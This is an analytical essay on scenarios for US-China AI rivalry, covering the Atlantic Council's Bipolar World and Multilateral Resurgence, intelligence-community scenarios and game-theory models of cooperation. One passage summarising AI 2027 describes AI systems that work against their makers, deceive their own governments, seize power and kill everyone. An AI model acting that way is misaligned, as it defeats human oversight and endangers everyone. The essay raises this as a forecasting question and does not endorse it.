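# A bipolar US-China technology order or a multilateral revival after a crisis: the two scenarios and the evidence

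## What are the two scenarios, and where do they come from?

Bipolar World and Multilateral Resurgence are two scenarios for how the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI) might develop. Planners use scenarios, which are coherent stories of possible futures, to test their plans rather than to predict what will happen. In Bipolar World, competition between the two powers crowds out cooperation on technology and most other matters, and other countries have to side with one or the other. In Multilateral Resurgence, the rivalry continues until it leads to a confrontation as dangerous as the Cuban Missile Crisis. Frightened, both governments deliberately reduce the rivalry and begin to write rules that other states later adopt.

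The two scenarios, a bipolar US-China technology order and a multilateral revival after a crisis, come from *Smart Partnerships amid Great Power Competition* (Burrows and Mueller-Kaler, 2021), a report for the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler gave each scenario two paragraphs near the end of the report. They also wrote a third, An Unequal World, which they called "probably the base case".

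### The terms

Burrows and Mueller-Kaler use the terms "bipolarity" and "decoupling" without defining them, and the arguments about the two scenarios often depend on what those terms mean.

Polarity is the number of states so powerful that all the others have to plan around them. A unipolar system has one such state, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has several. A bipolar technology order is a stricter condition than bipolarity alone, because the United States and China must each lead a separate technology bloc and other states must largely choose between them. Two countries could lead the world in AI by a wide margin without creating such an order if countries like Brazil, Indonesia and France kept buying freely from both.

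In multilateral diplomacy, three or more states deal with each other under rules that bind them all alike, whereas in bilateral diplomacy two states can agree on whatever suits them both. A US-Chinese agreement on autonomous weapons would be bilateral even if it mattered to every other country, and it would become multilateral only if others joined on the same terms. A stricter definition would also require that the others had helped write those terms. If the two powers settle matters between themselves and other states have little say, the result is a two-power condominium, which in its first year or two is easy to mistake for a multilateral revival.

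Decoupling is the cutting of trade, investment, research and data ties between the US and Chinese economies, and it comes in degrees. An AI system depends on a technology stack, the layers from chips and data centres up to models and applications, and the two economies can separate at one layer while staying connected at the next. For example, a firm in Jakarta might run a Chinese model on American chips. It is unclear whether such a firm has chosen a side, and a definition of bipolarity based on only one layer will misclassify it.

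### The 2021 report

A Rockefeller Foundation grant paid for the work and helped set up the Atlantic Council's GeoTech Center, which opened in March 2020. Mathew Burrows had spent 28 years at the State Department and the Central Intelligence Agency. He spent the last ten at the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the US government, and was the main drafter of its *Global Trends 2030*. Julian Mueller-Kaler was a resident fellow at the Atlantic Council.

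Over about a year they held meetings in Paris, Brussels and Berlin, travelled to Beijing and Shanghai, and met Indian and African experts online. They asked how countries could work together on data, AI and other new technologies despite growing political divisions. Much of what they heard went into the scenarios nearly unchanged. In Paris, State Department officials said the United States would not cooperate with China on AI as long as China remained undemocratic and extended its authoritarian control, and they urged European democracies to refuse as well. German participants feared being forced to choose a side. Many of the Indian experts disliked the idea of every investment decision becoming a binary choice, though they were also growing warier of Chinese money.

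Chinese officials mostly said they did not want decoupling and were open to common regulatory frameworks, which many of their Western counterparts thought might stifle innovation. But Burrows and Mueller-Kaler also heard that some people in Beijing's policy circles welcomed the American pressure because it exposed weaknesses that China could then repair. This gets only one sentence in the report, but it is important because if part of the Chinese leadership saw decoupling as useful, Bipolar World did not depend on Washington alone.

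### How people build scenarios, and how these two came about

Scenario planners start from drivers, the forces that determine which future comes about, such as export controls or domestic politics. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the British Government Office for Science, calls a driver a "critical uncertainty" if it is very important and its outcome is unknown. In the method the Office describes at greatest length, workshop participants collect ten or more critical uncertainties and turn each into a line between two opposite outcomes. They choose two lines that are important and independent of each other, cross them to make four boxes, and write a story for each box. For a project on net zero emissions, the Office crossed social cohesion and trust with growth and technological progress to produce four possible societies.

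This two-axis matrix is the standard method in scenario planning. *The current state of scenario development* (2007) credits it to Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), in *Scenarios*, also call it the most widely used approach, but say the futurist Jay Ogilvy developed it.

Burrows and Mueller-Kaler instead built their scenarios by extending trends that their discussion groups had observed. This keeps the scenarios close to what informed people see and avoids reducing a messy subject to two dimensions. But it doesn't ensure that the scenarios exclude one another or that together they cover all the possibilities.

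Placing the three scenarios on two axes after the fact shows that one combination is missing. One axis runs from US-Chinese rivalry to US-Chinese cooperation, and the other measures how much say other states have over the rules. Bipolar World combines rivalry with little say for other states. Multilateral Resurgence is meant to combine cooperation with a real say. An Unequal World fits fairly well as a combination of rivalry and a real say, since the European Union sets many of the norms in that scenario. None of the three describes a two-power condominium, in which Washington and Beijing cooperate and other states have little say. These axes are only one choice among many, but a group using them would almost certainly have noticed the missing combination.

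The report also gives no probabilities, target dates or indicators (observable facts, chosen in advance, that should appear more often on one path than on another). Omitting probabilities is ordinary practice, and the same British office does so deliberately in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Omitting dates is a more serious fault, because an undated story could always still come true, so no later event can prove it wrong. The Office generally advises setting scenarios at least five years ahead, and more often ten to twenty, and its AI scenarios are tied to 2030. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler give only two clues to timing, a mention of "a Biden administration" in one story and the word "post-pandemic" in the other, which together point vaguely to the 2020s.

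Without indicators, the wording of a scenario can be read loosely. In Multilateral Resurgence, states pass "international frameworks for AI regulations", and a generous reader could count almost any summit declaration as one. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its own AI scenarios from parameters with stated thresholds. It counts a multilateral agreement only if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, set up a binding framework that restricts the development of models above some threshold. People who dispute these criteria can still agree on whether they have been met.

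There is also some confusion over whether the scenarios are forecasts. The Atlantic Council's *AI, China, and the global quest for digital sovereignty* (2021), the notice for the launch event, refers to scenarios "forecasting where an AI-powered world might be headed". Burrows and Mueller-Kaler had made a more modest claim, presenting scenario analysis as a way to think through possible futures and the policies that might shift the course from one to another.

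### The claims, one by one

Each scenario combines several claims, some of which could come true while others fail. The table lists these claims separately, and its last column gives what Burrows and Mueller-Kaler reported as already happening when they wrote. In the table, 5G is the mobile-network standard over which Washington was then fighting Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. Secondary sanctions are penalties on firms in third countries for dealing with a target. A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as a hotline or advance notice, that lowers the risk of misreading the other side.

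| Scenario | Claim | Already under way by January 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar World | Forced choice: countries in Europe and Asia have to pick Washington or Beijing | Partly: US officials urged Europeans not to work with China on technology |
| Bipolar World | A price on Chinese 5G: adopters lose US intelligence assistance and perhaps economic or security partnerships | Partly: Washington threatened countermeasures against friends and foes alike |
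| Bipolar World | Secondary sanctions: Washington threatens technology firms in Europe, Japan, South Korea, the Middle East and India that keep Chinese or Russian partners | Nothing so broad |
| Bipolar World | Continuity: the Biden administration goes on decoupling and tries to isolate China | Yes, under Trump |
| Bipolar World | Students: Western universities push Chinese students out | Partly: US restrictions in certain disciplines |
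| Bipolar World | New firewalls: the United States, as well as China, blocks the flow of knowledge | Partly: US bans on some Chinese companies |
| Bipolar World | Military turn: AI development shifts towards military uses and quantum technology | Partly: Beijing saw AI as a tool for defence |
| Bipolar World | Weaker institutions: multilateral bodies lose still more power | Yes, to a degree |
| Bipolar World | Slower innovation across the world | No evidence offered |
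| Multilateral Resurgence | Crisis: US-Chinese confrontations on the scale of the Cuban Missile Crisis | No |
| Multilateral Resurgence | Step back: both governments see that unrestrained competition could destroy them both | No |
| Multilateral Resurgence | Confidence-building measures, such as high-level visits, and more openness about technology | Only below government level: Chinese organisations still wanted ties with US universities and think tanks |
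| Multilateral Resurgence | Exchange: Chinese researchers return to the United States, and China admits US academics to some institutes | No, the reverse |
| Multilateral Resurgence | Joint work on reform of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | No |
| Multilateral Resurgence | Talks on standards for autonomous weapons, and on ethics, safety and privacy | Barely: the G20 group of large economies agreed on AI principles in 2019 |
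| Multilateral Resurgence | Accession: other states sign up later | No |
| Multilateral Resurgence | Wider diffusion: common rules speed research and carry technology to developing countries, with universal 5G | No |

Most of the Bipolar World claims say that something already happening in 2020 will go further. This made the scenario plausible, but it also makes those claims a weak test of it. A new American restriction on Chinese students, for example, would fit both Bipolar World and a simple continuation of 2020. The stronger tests are the broad secondary sanctions, the slowdown in innovation and, above all, the claim in the opening line that competition edges out "any possibility of cooperation". Taken literally, that claim would be refuted by one working US-Chinese agreement on anything.

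In the story, both powers put pressure on other countries, but those countries don't divide neatly into two blocs. Southeast Asian countries refuse American terms for economic reasons and lean towards Beijing. The Gulf states rely on Washington's protection but resist it because most of their oil now goes to East Asia. The European Union tries to shield its companies, with mixed success. Some countries want to stay neutral and risk falling behind because neither side helps them.

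Each claim in Multilateral Resurgence depends on the one before it. Without the crisis there is no step back, without the step back there are no talks, and without the talks there is nothing for others to join. The whole sequence is therefore less likely than its least likely step. To use invented numbers, if six steps each had an 80% chance of following from the one before, all six would happen about one time in four. The Bipolar World claims reinforce one another but mostly don't depend on one another, so some could come true without the rest. If Multilateral Resurgence stopped halfway, there would be a crisis with no revival after it.

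The trigger is also the vaguest part, because Burrows and Mueller-Kaler do not say what the confrontations are about, whether AI is involved, or how close they come to war. They write of "the 1963 Cuban Missile Crisis", though the crisis took place in October 1962. They also published the scenarios as separate web articles, *A bipolar world*, *An unequal world* and *A multilateral resurgence* (all 2021), and the last repeats the error. The wrong date does not affect the argument, but it suggests that they used the crisis more as shorthand for danger than as a case they had studied.

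In this story, the recovery follows "years of protectionism, competition, and confrontation", a long recession in the developing world and widespread political upheaval. Those years look very much like Bipolar World, which ends with the likelihood of conflict rising over time, so Bipolar World could be the first half of this story. Export bans, expelled students and idle institutions would fit both. The scenarios differ only at the crisis or after it, when the two governments either step back or do not.

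Both scenarios are also dated. They include 5G but leave out chips, which is a large omission in any account of who can build AI.

### The third scenario

An Unequal World is mainly about how new technology widens inequality within and between countries. In it, the pandemic has left governments too short of money to respond. India's AI developers leave for the United States and Europe, and those who stay build for Western firms and wealthy customers. Automation spreads from low-skilled work to the professions.

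Yet it describes the middle ground between the other two in the most detail. In that scenario, the United States and China are still racing in AI, "but not to the point of eliminating all cooperation", because instability at home gives each a reason to maintain a minimum of it. The European Union builds on its privacy law and presses for international regulation of dual-use systems such as autonomous weapons. The G20 draws up benchmarks for AI safety and security. More countries join the CPTPP, the Pacific trade pact, partly for its standards on electronic commerce. American alternatives to Huawei's network equipment catch on, and the United States consolidates its lead.

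Burrows and Mueller-Kaler's base case is a third path, in which a fair amount of multilateral rule-making goes on without a near-catastrophe to prompt it. If this path is open, a bipolar order and a revival after a crisis are not the only options. The third path also overlaps with the other two. A world can be both unequal and bipolar, and the bad years in Multilateral Resurgence, with their impoverished middle classes, are unequal in the same way as the base case.

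The report's closing pages move away from its base case, stating that the world "is headed toward geopolitical bipolarity" and that conflict might be only a question of time. Perhaps An Unequal World was meant to describe the present and Bipolar World the direction of change, but the report does not say so. It also gives no probabilities, so there is no way to tell how far its assessment had shifted.

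The same pages contain the closest thing to a forecast of the other path. Many participants worried that it might take a catastrophe for humanity to grasp what these technologies could do and see the need for international regulation. This differs from Multilateral Resurgence, in which two states come to fear their rivalry after a confrontation. The catastrophe the participants described would make people fear the technology, and it might happen without a confrontation.

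## How do other scenario sets treat the same rivalry?

Before the 2021 report, Burrows had already written a scenario, Fusion, in which a war scare between India and Pakistan brings the United States and China together. It is the most hopeful scenario in the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012). Other scenario writers have since kept the cooperation but used a different trigger or none.

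### Somebody else's war

The Council wrote Fusion as a speech by an invented archaeologist. In the speech, growth has been slow, China has raised its military spending, and friction between the great powers reminds people of the years before 1914. During a drought, Pakistan accuses India of refusing to open its dams along the Indus, India suspects Pakistan of involvement in a plot to blow up the Mumbai stock exchange, and the Indian army mobilises. Beijing sends a secret envoy to Washington with a ceasefire plan, and the two governments take it to the UN Security Council together. China offers Pakistan large amounts of aid if it stops retaliating, while the United States and Europe threaten India with sanctions if it does not withdraw. The plan works, and the American and Chinese leaders win Nobel Peace Prizes.

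After that, cooperation spreads. The two powers set up ways to share inventions worldwide, China begins political reform, multilateral institutions become more inclusive, and the world economy nearly doubles by 2030. The National Intelligence Council attributes this only partly to the war scare. Much also depended on the two leaders' personal ties and their willingness to overrule officials who objected to working with the other side, and the envoy might have achieved nothing under different leaders.

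In the same report's worst case, Stalled Engines, a much deadlier crisis ends multilateral cooperation instead of reviving it. A virus kills tens of millions of people, and rich countries try to seal themselves off from the poor ones where it started. The United States had already turned inward, which partly explains the different outcome. Rich countries in Stalled Engines also think they can protect themselves through isolation, and they are partly right, while the two leaders in Fusion see a major war in South Asia as a danger to everyone.

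The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* (2017) returned to South Asia with a grimmer scenario, Orbits, written as the memoirs of a US national security adviser. By the mid-2020s, China and Russia are asserting control over their own regions, and several near misses lead nobody to change course. A Chinese underwater drone collides with a Japanese coast guard ship off the Senkaku islands, hackers attack European financial centres, and Iran threatens Saudi energy and desalination plants with missiles. In 2028, India and Pakistan abandon a water treaty, explosions hit New Delhi, and cyber attacks leave both sides unsure of what is happening. AI systems that advise military commanders wrongly classify signals meant to deter as aggression, and the war leads to the first use of a nuclear weapon since 1945.

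In Orbits, the United States defuses the crisis with China's help, and the two presidents share a Nobel Peace Prize. Confidence-building measures follow, along with arms control agreements that include Russia. The peace is narrower than in Fusion because the powers keep competing and cooperate only where their interests overlap. *If Today's Geopolitical Trends Continue*, a HuffPost article by someone who worked on the report, says Orbits described the track the world already seemed to be on, with nationalism and domestic insecurity rising.

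In Orbits, near misses aren't enough to end the complacency. The adviser says that it took "a mushroom cloud in a desert". The crisis in Multilateral Resurgence is less severe, a near miss on the scale of the Cuban Missile Crisis. These events are invented, so they show what the writers found believable rather than how governments learn.

In Fusion and Orbits, Washington and Beijing are outsiders to a quarrel between India and Pakistan, who suffer most of the harm. They can mediate without either giving way to the other. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler moved the crisis to the US-Chinese relationship, where each government would have a public to answer to and a reason to blame the other. Their scenario therefore also requires more of the two governments, because making peace between two other countries is a much easier way to build trust than backing down from a fight with each other.

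### Burrows changes the trigger

By 2016 Burrows had become more pessimistic. A large war between the United States or NATO and either Russia or China had seemed almost unthinkable in 2012, but in *Global risks 2035* Burrows (2016) called the higher risk of major conflict the biggest change since then. In his base case, Fragmented World, globalisation slows and the great powers cooperate on a few matters, such as climate change. This could slide into a New Cold War, with China, Russia and their partners on one side and the United States, Europe, Japan and other allies on the other. He thought conflict would be almost inevitable in such a world. The things he thought might speed up the slide included an American government that put high tariffs on Chinese goods and broke with its European partners.

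Burrows wrote that he would have liked to include a scenario in which a more cohesive order emerged, but that its chances over the next two decades "appear slim". His closest scenario is Strange Bedfellows, in which terrorists and criminals acquire cyber and biological weapons and states band together against them. The states cooperate selectively, to keep dangerous technology in government hands, and they build nothing like the reformed institutions of Fusion.

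Burrows also considered what would follow if the United States and China fought. A Chinese victory would make Beijing more assertive, and Washington would try to rally other countries against it. A Chinese defeat would probably bring a fiercer nationalist to power. Either outcome would probably lead to a new cold war, and Burrows thought the worst effect might be to convince each side that it could not trust the other. A confrontation that both sides called off before any fighting might leave less bitterness, but his analysis still gives a reason to doubt that a direct clash would have the same effect as a war scare in South Asia.

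Burrows (2019), in *Global risks 2035 update*, judged that the world was slipping into A New Bipolarity, with China at the centre of one economic sphere and the United States and Europe at the centre of the other. In the scenario World Restored, economic problems push the two sides back towards cooperation. Trade barriers slow growth everywhere, containing China becomes too expensive for the United States, and China finds that it cannot speed up innovation while suppressing freedoms. Middle-class voters in the West throw out nationalist governments, and China eases Xi Jinping out of office. The G20 then agrees a new round of trade talks, and the leading powers limit military spending and negotiate conventions on space, biological and cyber weapons.

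Within a decade, Burrows had used a foreign war, a common enemy, economic exhaustion and finally a direct confrontation as turning points in the rivalry. Except in Strange Bedfellows, the outcome is nearly the same. Trying several routes to one outcome is arguably good scenario planning, but it also suggests that he was more confident that the rivalry could end in broad cooperation than about how that would happen. The Cuba-style crisis in the 2021 report therefore deserves less weight.

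### Cooperation without a US-Chinese clash

The National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040*, a chapter of *Global Trends 2040*, came out in March 2021, two months after the Atlantic Council report. It presents five scenarios for the same rivalry, and none requires the United States and China to come close to war.

In Competitive Coexistence, the American and Chinese economies are doing badly after a long trade war and years of tight investment restrictions. Each government concludes that it needs the other in order to prosper, and in the 2030s they agree to protect their most important shared economic interests. They still lead rival camps, spy on each other and launch cyber attacks. But they intervene to stop small conflicts from growing, and the National Intelligence Council rated the risk of major war in this scenario as low. Large corporations manage much of the trade and information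 flow between the camps.

The story is weak in assuming that economic pain pushes governments together. Voters who are worse off could just as easily blame the foreign rival, and the trade war in the story lasts for years before anyone relents. But economic pain is a safer trigger than a crisis, because the two governments can respond slowly, or badly at first, without starting a war.

Separate Silos resembles Bipolar World but has five blocs instead of two. Trade disputes, job losses and security fears lead states to put up barriers, and blocs form around the United States, China, the European Union, Russia and India. Most of the world ends up behind internet firewalls, innovation declines, and international organisations weaken. More countries acquire nuclear weapons, although the National Intelligence Council expected the larger militaries to avoid fighting each other directly. Several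 effects that Burrows and Mueller-Kaler attributed to bipolarity therefore also appear with five blocs. Weak institutions and slow innovation may result from fragmentation in general, in which case observing them would not show that the world had become bipolar.

Tragedy and Mobilization comes closest to a multilateral revival. In the early 2030s, fisheries collapse, harvests fail and famine spreads around the world. Unrest brings down governments, and thousands die in three days of violence in Philadelphia after rumours of a bread shortage. Green parties win elections in Europe, and the European Union starts a campaign at the United Nations to expand aid. China, badly hurt by the famine and anxious to calm its cities, backs the campaign. The United States joins slowly, despite strong resistance at home, while Russia and some oil exporters hold out.

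Here, other states help write the rules from the start. The new body, a Human Security Council created with developing countries, admits non-state groups as well as governments. It requires members to take verifiable steps and expels those that don't comply. In Multilateral Resurgence, the two powers begin alone and hope that others will sign later, whereas here one of the two powers joins late.

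The famine also harms ordinary people in both countries, and their anger lasts for years and changes who governs. A missile crisis that ended in time would not harm them, and leaders frightened by it might return to their old habits once the danger had passed, particularly if the public never learned how close war had come.

Yet disaster doesn't reliably have this effect. The National Intelligence Council grouped Tragedy and Mobilization with Separate Silos because in both a severe global shock forces radical change. States respond by building a common institution in Tragedy and Mobilization, but close themselves off from one another in Separate Silos.

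### When AI is part of the danger

AI is absent from most of these scenarios or plays a minor part. It is more important in *Three worlds in 2035*, a later set by Engelke, Lindsay and Saffo from the Atlantic Council. In one of its scenarios, The Reluctant International Order, a doomsday cult uses AI in 2029 to help engineer a deadlier and more contagious strain of smallpox. Intelligence services and INTERPOL stop the release at the last minute. Most governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, then support a new body to cover the use of AI in biology, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body's members include technology firms and scientific organisations as well as states.

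In this near-catastrophe, neither power threatens the other. Leaders cooperate because they accept that no country can keep a pandemic out by itself, whereas rich countries in Stalled Engines conclude the opposite. Cooperation is easier because Washington and Beijing had already chosen coexistence and were both working to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Engelke and colleagues treat the result, one new agency, as better than retreat but not as a revival of the international order.

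The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (2025) by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, gives much more power to the technology itself. American and Chinese developers build systems that increasingly do AI research themselves. The story divides when a leak reveals that the leading American system may be working against its makers. In one ending the Americans keep racing, and in the other they slow down and rebuild the system in a form they can monitor.

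Both endings of *AI 2027* include an arms build-up followed by a US-Chinese deal, with AI systems doing much of the negotiating. In the race ending, each side's systems deceive their own government, and the deal helps them take power and eventually kill everyone. In the slower ending, the American system is loyal, but the Chinese one bargains away China's interests. Neither deal would meet the Centre for Future Generations' threshold for a multilateral agreement. *AI 2027* also raises the possibility that a government could sign a treaty on the advice of a system it no longer controls, so a treaty would not necessarily be a sign of progress.

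*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) is a strategic argument without characters or plot. It assumes that governments fail to agree on any way of preventing dangerous AI, and that AI could give one power an overwhelming advantage. The race then ends in one country's dominance, in a war started by a country about to lose, or in a loss of control over the AI that could destroy humanity. Since the failure to agree is an assumption, the paper is not evidence about whether a scare would make governments cooperate. But its argument does suggest that they might never get a useful scare, because a country that expected to lose everything would have less reason to back down than Moscow had in 1962.

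The table compares the stories in which Washington and Beijing start cooperating. The third column lists who the trigger harms before any cooperation begins.

| Scenario | Trigger | Who is harmed | Who cooperates | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion (2012) | War scare between India and Pakistan | India and Pakistan | United States and China, then most of the world | None |
| Strange Bedfellows (2016) | Terrorists and criminals with cyber and biological weapons | States in general | Most states, on selected matters | None specified |
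| Orbits (2017) | Nuclear use in South Asia | India and Pakistan | United States, China and later Russia | Misreads military signals |
| World Restored (2019) | Slow growth and popular unrest | Middle classes in many countries | G20 governments | One field of the earlier rivalry |
| Multilateral Resurgence (2021) | US-Chinese confrontation | Possibly nobody | United States and China, then others | Subject of the new rules |
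| Competitive Coexistence (2021) | Economic frustration | People in weak economies | United States and China, mainly on trade | None specified |
| Tragedy and Mobilization (2021) | Global famine | People everywhere | European Union, China, developing countries and non-state groups, with the United States later | None |
| The Reluctant International Order | Foiled smallpox attack | Nobody | Most governments, technology firms and scientists | Helps to make the weapon, then comes under the new body |
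| *AI 2027*, both endings (2025) | Arms build-up | Nobody before the deal | United States and China | Builds the weapons and negotiates the deal |

Multilateral Resurgence and *AI 2027* are the only scenarios in which the two powers' hostility to each other brings them together. In the others, they respond to an outside danger or to their own economic troubles. The rarity of direct confrontation as a trigger doesn't rule it out, because scenario writers copy one another and their plots are not real cases. But nobody in this literature argues for this unusual choice at any length.

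### What the pair leaves out

Bipolar World and Multilateral Resurgence leave out several possibilities that these other scenarios include, and the most serious is a crisis that becomes a war. Multilateral Resurgence begins after both powers have survived the crisis, so it assumes good luck. The narrator of Orbits admits "we were lucky", and his world goes through three near misses and a nuclear explosion before anyone changes course. If each of those four crises had a 10% chance (an invented number) of growing into a war between the great powers, the chance of at least one such war would be about one in three. Anyone who hopes that a crisis will force the two governments to cooperate has to count the risk of war too.

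The pair also omits managed competition without a crisis, which matters almost as much. The 2021 report comes close to it in its third scenario, An Unequal World, but it is easy to miss because of the contrast between the other two. A trade truce or a new hotline would fit Competitive Coexistence, yet someone who had only the pair in mind would take it as the beginning of a multilateral revival. The omission could also affect policy, because officials who believe that only a near-catastrophe can change the relationship have little reason to work at ordinary diplomacy beforehand.

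Joint control by two powers is easier to overlook, because it looks like success. The Fusion scenario includes a period of it, in which Washington and Beijing agree on terms for South Asia and India learns that it will face sanctions if it refuses them. In 2012 the Council treated this as the start of something better for everyone, though an Indian reader may well have disagreed.

The two scenarios also assume that the United States and China remain roughly matched. In the National Intelligence Council's Renaissance of Democracies the United States leads, and in A World Adrift China is the leading state but not globally dominant. Engelke and colleagues go further in China Ascendant, where Taiwan's government accepts a settlement with Beijing in 2030 without a war. China gains ground through many small steps, none alarming enough to make Washington respond. Governments waiting for a Cuba-style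 crisis could miss this entirely. How much it matters that the two scenarios leave out dominance by one country depends on AI. At ordinary rates of progress, one country would probably need a decade or more to pull so far ahead. But if AI gave its owner an overwhelming advantage, as *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* supposes, dominance could come quickly and would belong near the top of the list of scenarios.

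The lack of a separate corporate future is a different kind of omission, since companies could be powerful in any of these worlds. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler mostly treat companies as targets of government pressure. In Competitive Coexistence, companies run much of the traffic between the camps, and in The Reluctant International Order, they sit on the governing body. It would be more useful to ask, for each scenario, whether the firms that build the systems would go along with what the governments had agreed than to add a corporate scenario.

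## Why would a bipolar technology order shut out cooperation?

Bipolar World opens with the claim that competition between the United States and China leaves no room for cooperation. Scholars of international relations have described several processes that could produce this result, and each can lead to the next. AI has military uses, so each government fears the other's progress. That fear makes it wary of any agreement that might benefit the other side more. Each then exploits the other's dependence on its technology, the victim retaliates and tries to become self-sufficient, and both press third countries to take sides. The sequence is plausible, but at several points it could lead to a bargain instead.

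### From a shared technology to mutual fear

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews 62 academic publications on the idea of an "AI cold war", along with policy documents. The literature that accepts the idea usually starts from the fact that AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Nuclear power is dual-use too, but AI is spread across industries and daily life, its future uses are unclear, and digital technology is harder to keep inside a border than a missile. A government that wants to deny its rival only military AI has no obvious way to separate it from civilian AI.

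The next step is the security dilemma, in which the measures one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. The second state responds, the first feels threatened in turn, and both can end up worse off even though neither wanted a fight. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the problem is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Experts disagree about whether AI favours attackers, but it clearly meets the second condition, since a system that finds flaws in software can be used to repair or exploit them.

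AI capabilities are also hard to measure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that governments could count planes and missiles, while assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Washington and Beijing could disagree about who is ahead, and each could enter a confrontation expecting to win.

A government that fears its partner will turn extra wealth or knowledge into military power considers who gains more from a deal, as well as its own benefit. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), expressed this concern with relative gains as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how much it minds falling behind. Suppose that joint research is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. If k is zero, Washington cares only about its own gain,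 so it values the deal at 3 and accepts. If k is 2, the value drops to −1, and Washington rejects the deal even though it would have benefited.

This concern about relative gains is strongest when there are only two powers. Duncan Snidal argues in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that when there are many states of similar size, one that refuses profitable deals falls behind the others, which keep trading among themselves. This is probably the best theoretical reason to think that bipolarity in particular makes cooperation harder. The argument is somewhat weaker if Japan, India and Europe can profit from a quarrel between the United States and China.

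### When dependence becomes a weapon

Many liberal scholars expected trade to limit such fears, because states that depend on each other hurt themselves by attacking. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, replied that the dependence is often lopsided. In a growing network, newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and users prefer a service that others already use. So a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic, and most of the important ones are in rich industrial countries, especially the United States. Firms built these centralised networks to save money, and governments later found they could use them for coercion.

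A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require laws and agencies that can compel the firms running the hub. The United States and its allies could do both through SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet, the United States could collect vast amounts of information, but it had no institutions for making American companies exclude other countries. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has too many suppliers for one government to control the flow.

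AI resembles banking more than oil. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal puts the American share of global GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power available for AI, at about 75 percent in May 2025. He also warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models during a dispute over tax or regulation.

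Farrell and Newman expected targeted states to respond by leaving the network, reshaping it or turning it against the stronger state. After the United States excluded the Chinese equipment maker ZTE from global supply chains, Beijing seems to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips and put more emphasis on making its own. Russia reacted similarly to Western threats to cut it off from SWIFT. Such a move can take years to work because networks are hard to leave, but a state has reason to stay only while it gains more than it loses by staying. Once it has its own supply, it also loses less if relations break down completely.

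China has since used a chokepoint of its own, announcing sweeping export controls in autumn 2025 on rare earths, minerals that go into semiconductors, car batteries and missile guidance systems. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the move "China versus the world". According to The Signal's *An age of coercion* (2026), one in three companies surveyed by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China said they were looking to move their sourcing elsewhere.

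Yet coercion on both sides can also produce agreements. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell treats a June 2025 "framework deal" between Washington and Beijing as the moment when the United States began to learn what it was like to have its own methods used against it. If each side can hurt the other, each has a reason for restraint and something to trade, but both disappear if the two sides become self-sufficient. On this reasoning, cooperation should be somewhat easier while each side knows it still depends on the other, and hardest once decoupling is complete.

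The last step is to pressure third states, since a chokepoint is of little use if the target can buy the same thing elsewhere. When Donald Trump reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States, and the French finance minister objected that Washington was not the "economic policeman of the planet". *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2023) notes that the United States now needs its allies more to make sanctions work. Governments can also recruit partners without threatening them. Edward Fishman, of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how Vice President JD Vance brought together ministers from more than 50 countries to try to break China's monopoly over rare earths.

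Pressure could also drive the partners away. Farrell and Newman thought the existing networks would change fastest if America's allies defected, because West European countries control some important hubs or could credibly build their own. The result would be a third centre of technology, which is not what Bipolar World describes.

### A worked example

A prisoner's dilemma shows how much patience cooperation requires. Two governments each choose whether to hold back on a dangerous line of AI development or press ahead. If both hold back, each gets R = 3, and if both press ahead, each gets P = 1. If only one presses ahead, it gets T = 5 and the other gets S = 0. In a single round, each government does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, so both get 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by holding back.

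Repetition can change this if each government holds back as long as the other does, but presses ahead for ever once the other has pressed ahead. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round, so a government with δ = 0.9 values a gain one round away at nine-tenths of the same gain today. Holding back for ever brings 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). Pressing ahead brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.50.

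Fear of disaster lowers P, because both governments now think worse of an unrestrained race. If P falls to 0.5, the threat of permanent defection deters more strongly and the threshold drops to 2/4.5, or about 0.44. Multilateral Resurgence expects a crisis to have roughly this effect, but with these payoffs the effect is small. It makes cooperation newly possible only for governments with a discount factor between 0.44 and 0.50, because more patient governments could already cooperate. Even if P fell almost to S, the threshold would remain just above 0.40.

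If P falls below S, the game becomes Chicken. Suppose each side now loses 1 when both press ahead, so P = −1. If its rival is certain to press ahead, a government does best to give way and get 0. Each government therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will not give way, perhaps by making public promises that would be humiliating to break. This brinkmanship succeeds if the other side yields first. The threat to press ahead forever also stops being credible, because a government that carried it out against a determined rival would lose 1 every round instead of nothing. Governments in a repeated game of Chicken can still cooperate, but they need a different threat, and they may disagree about which of them would have to yield.

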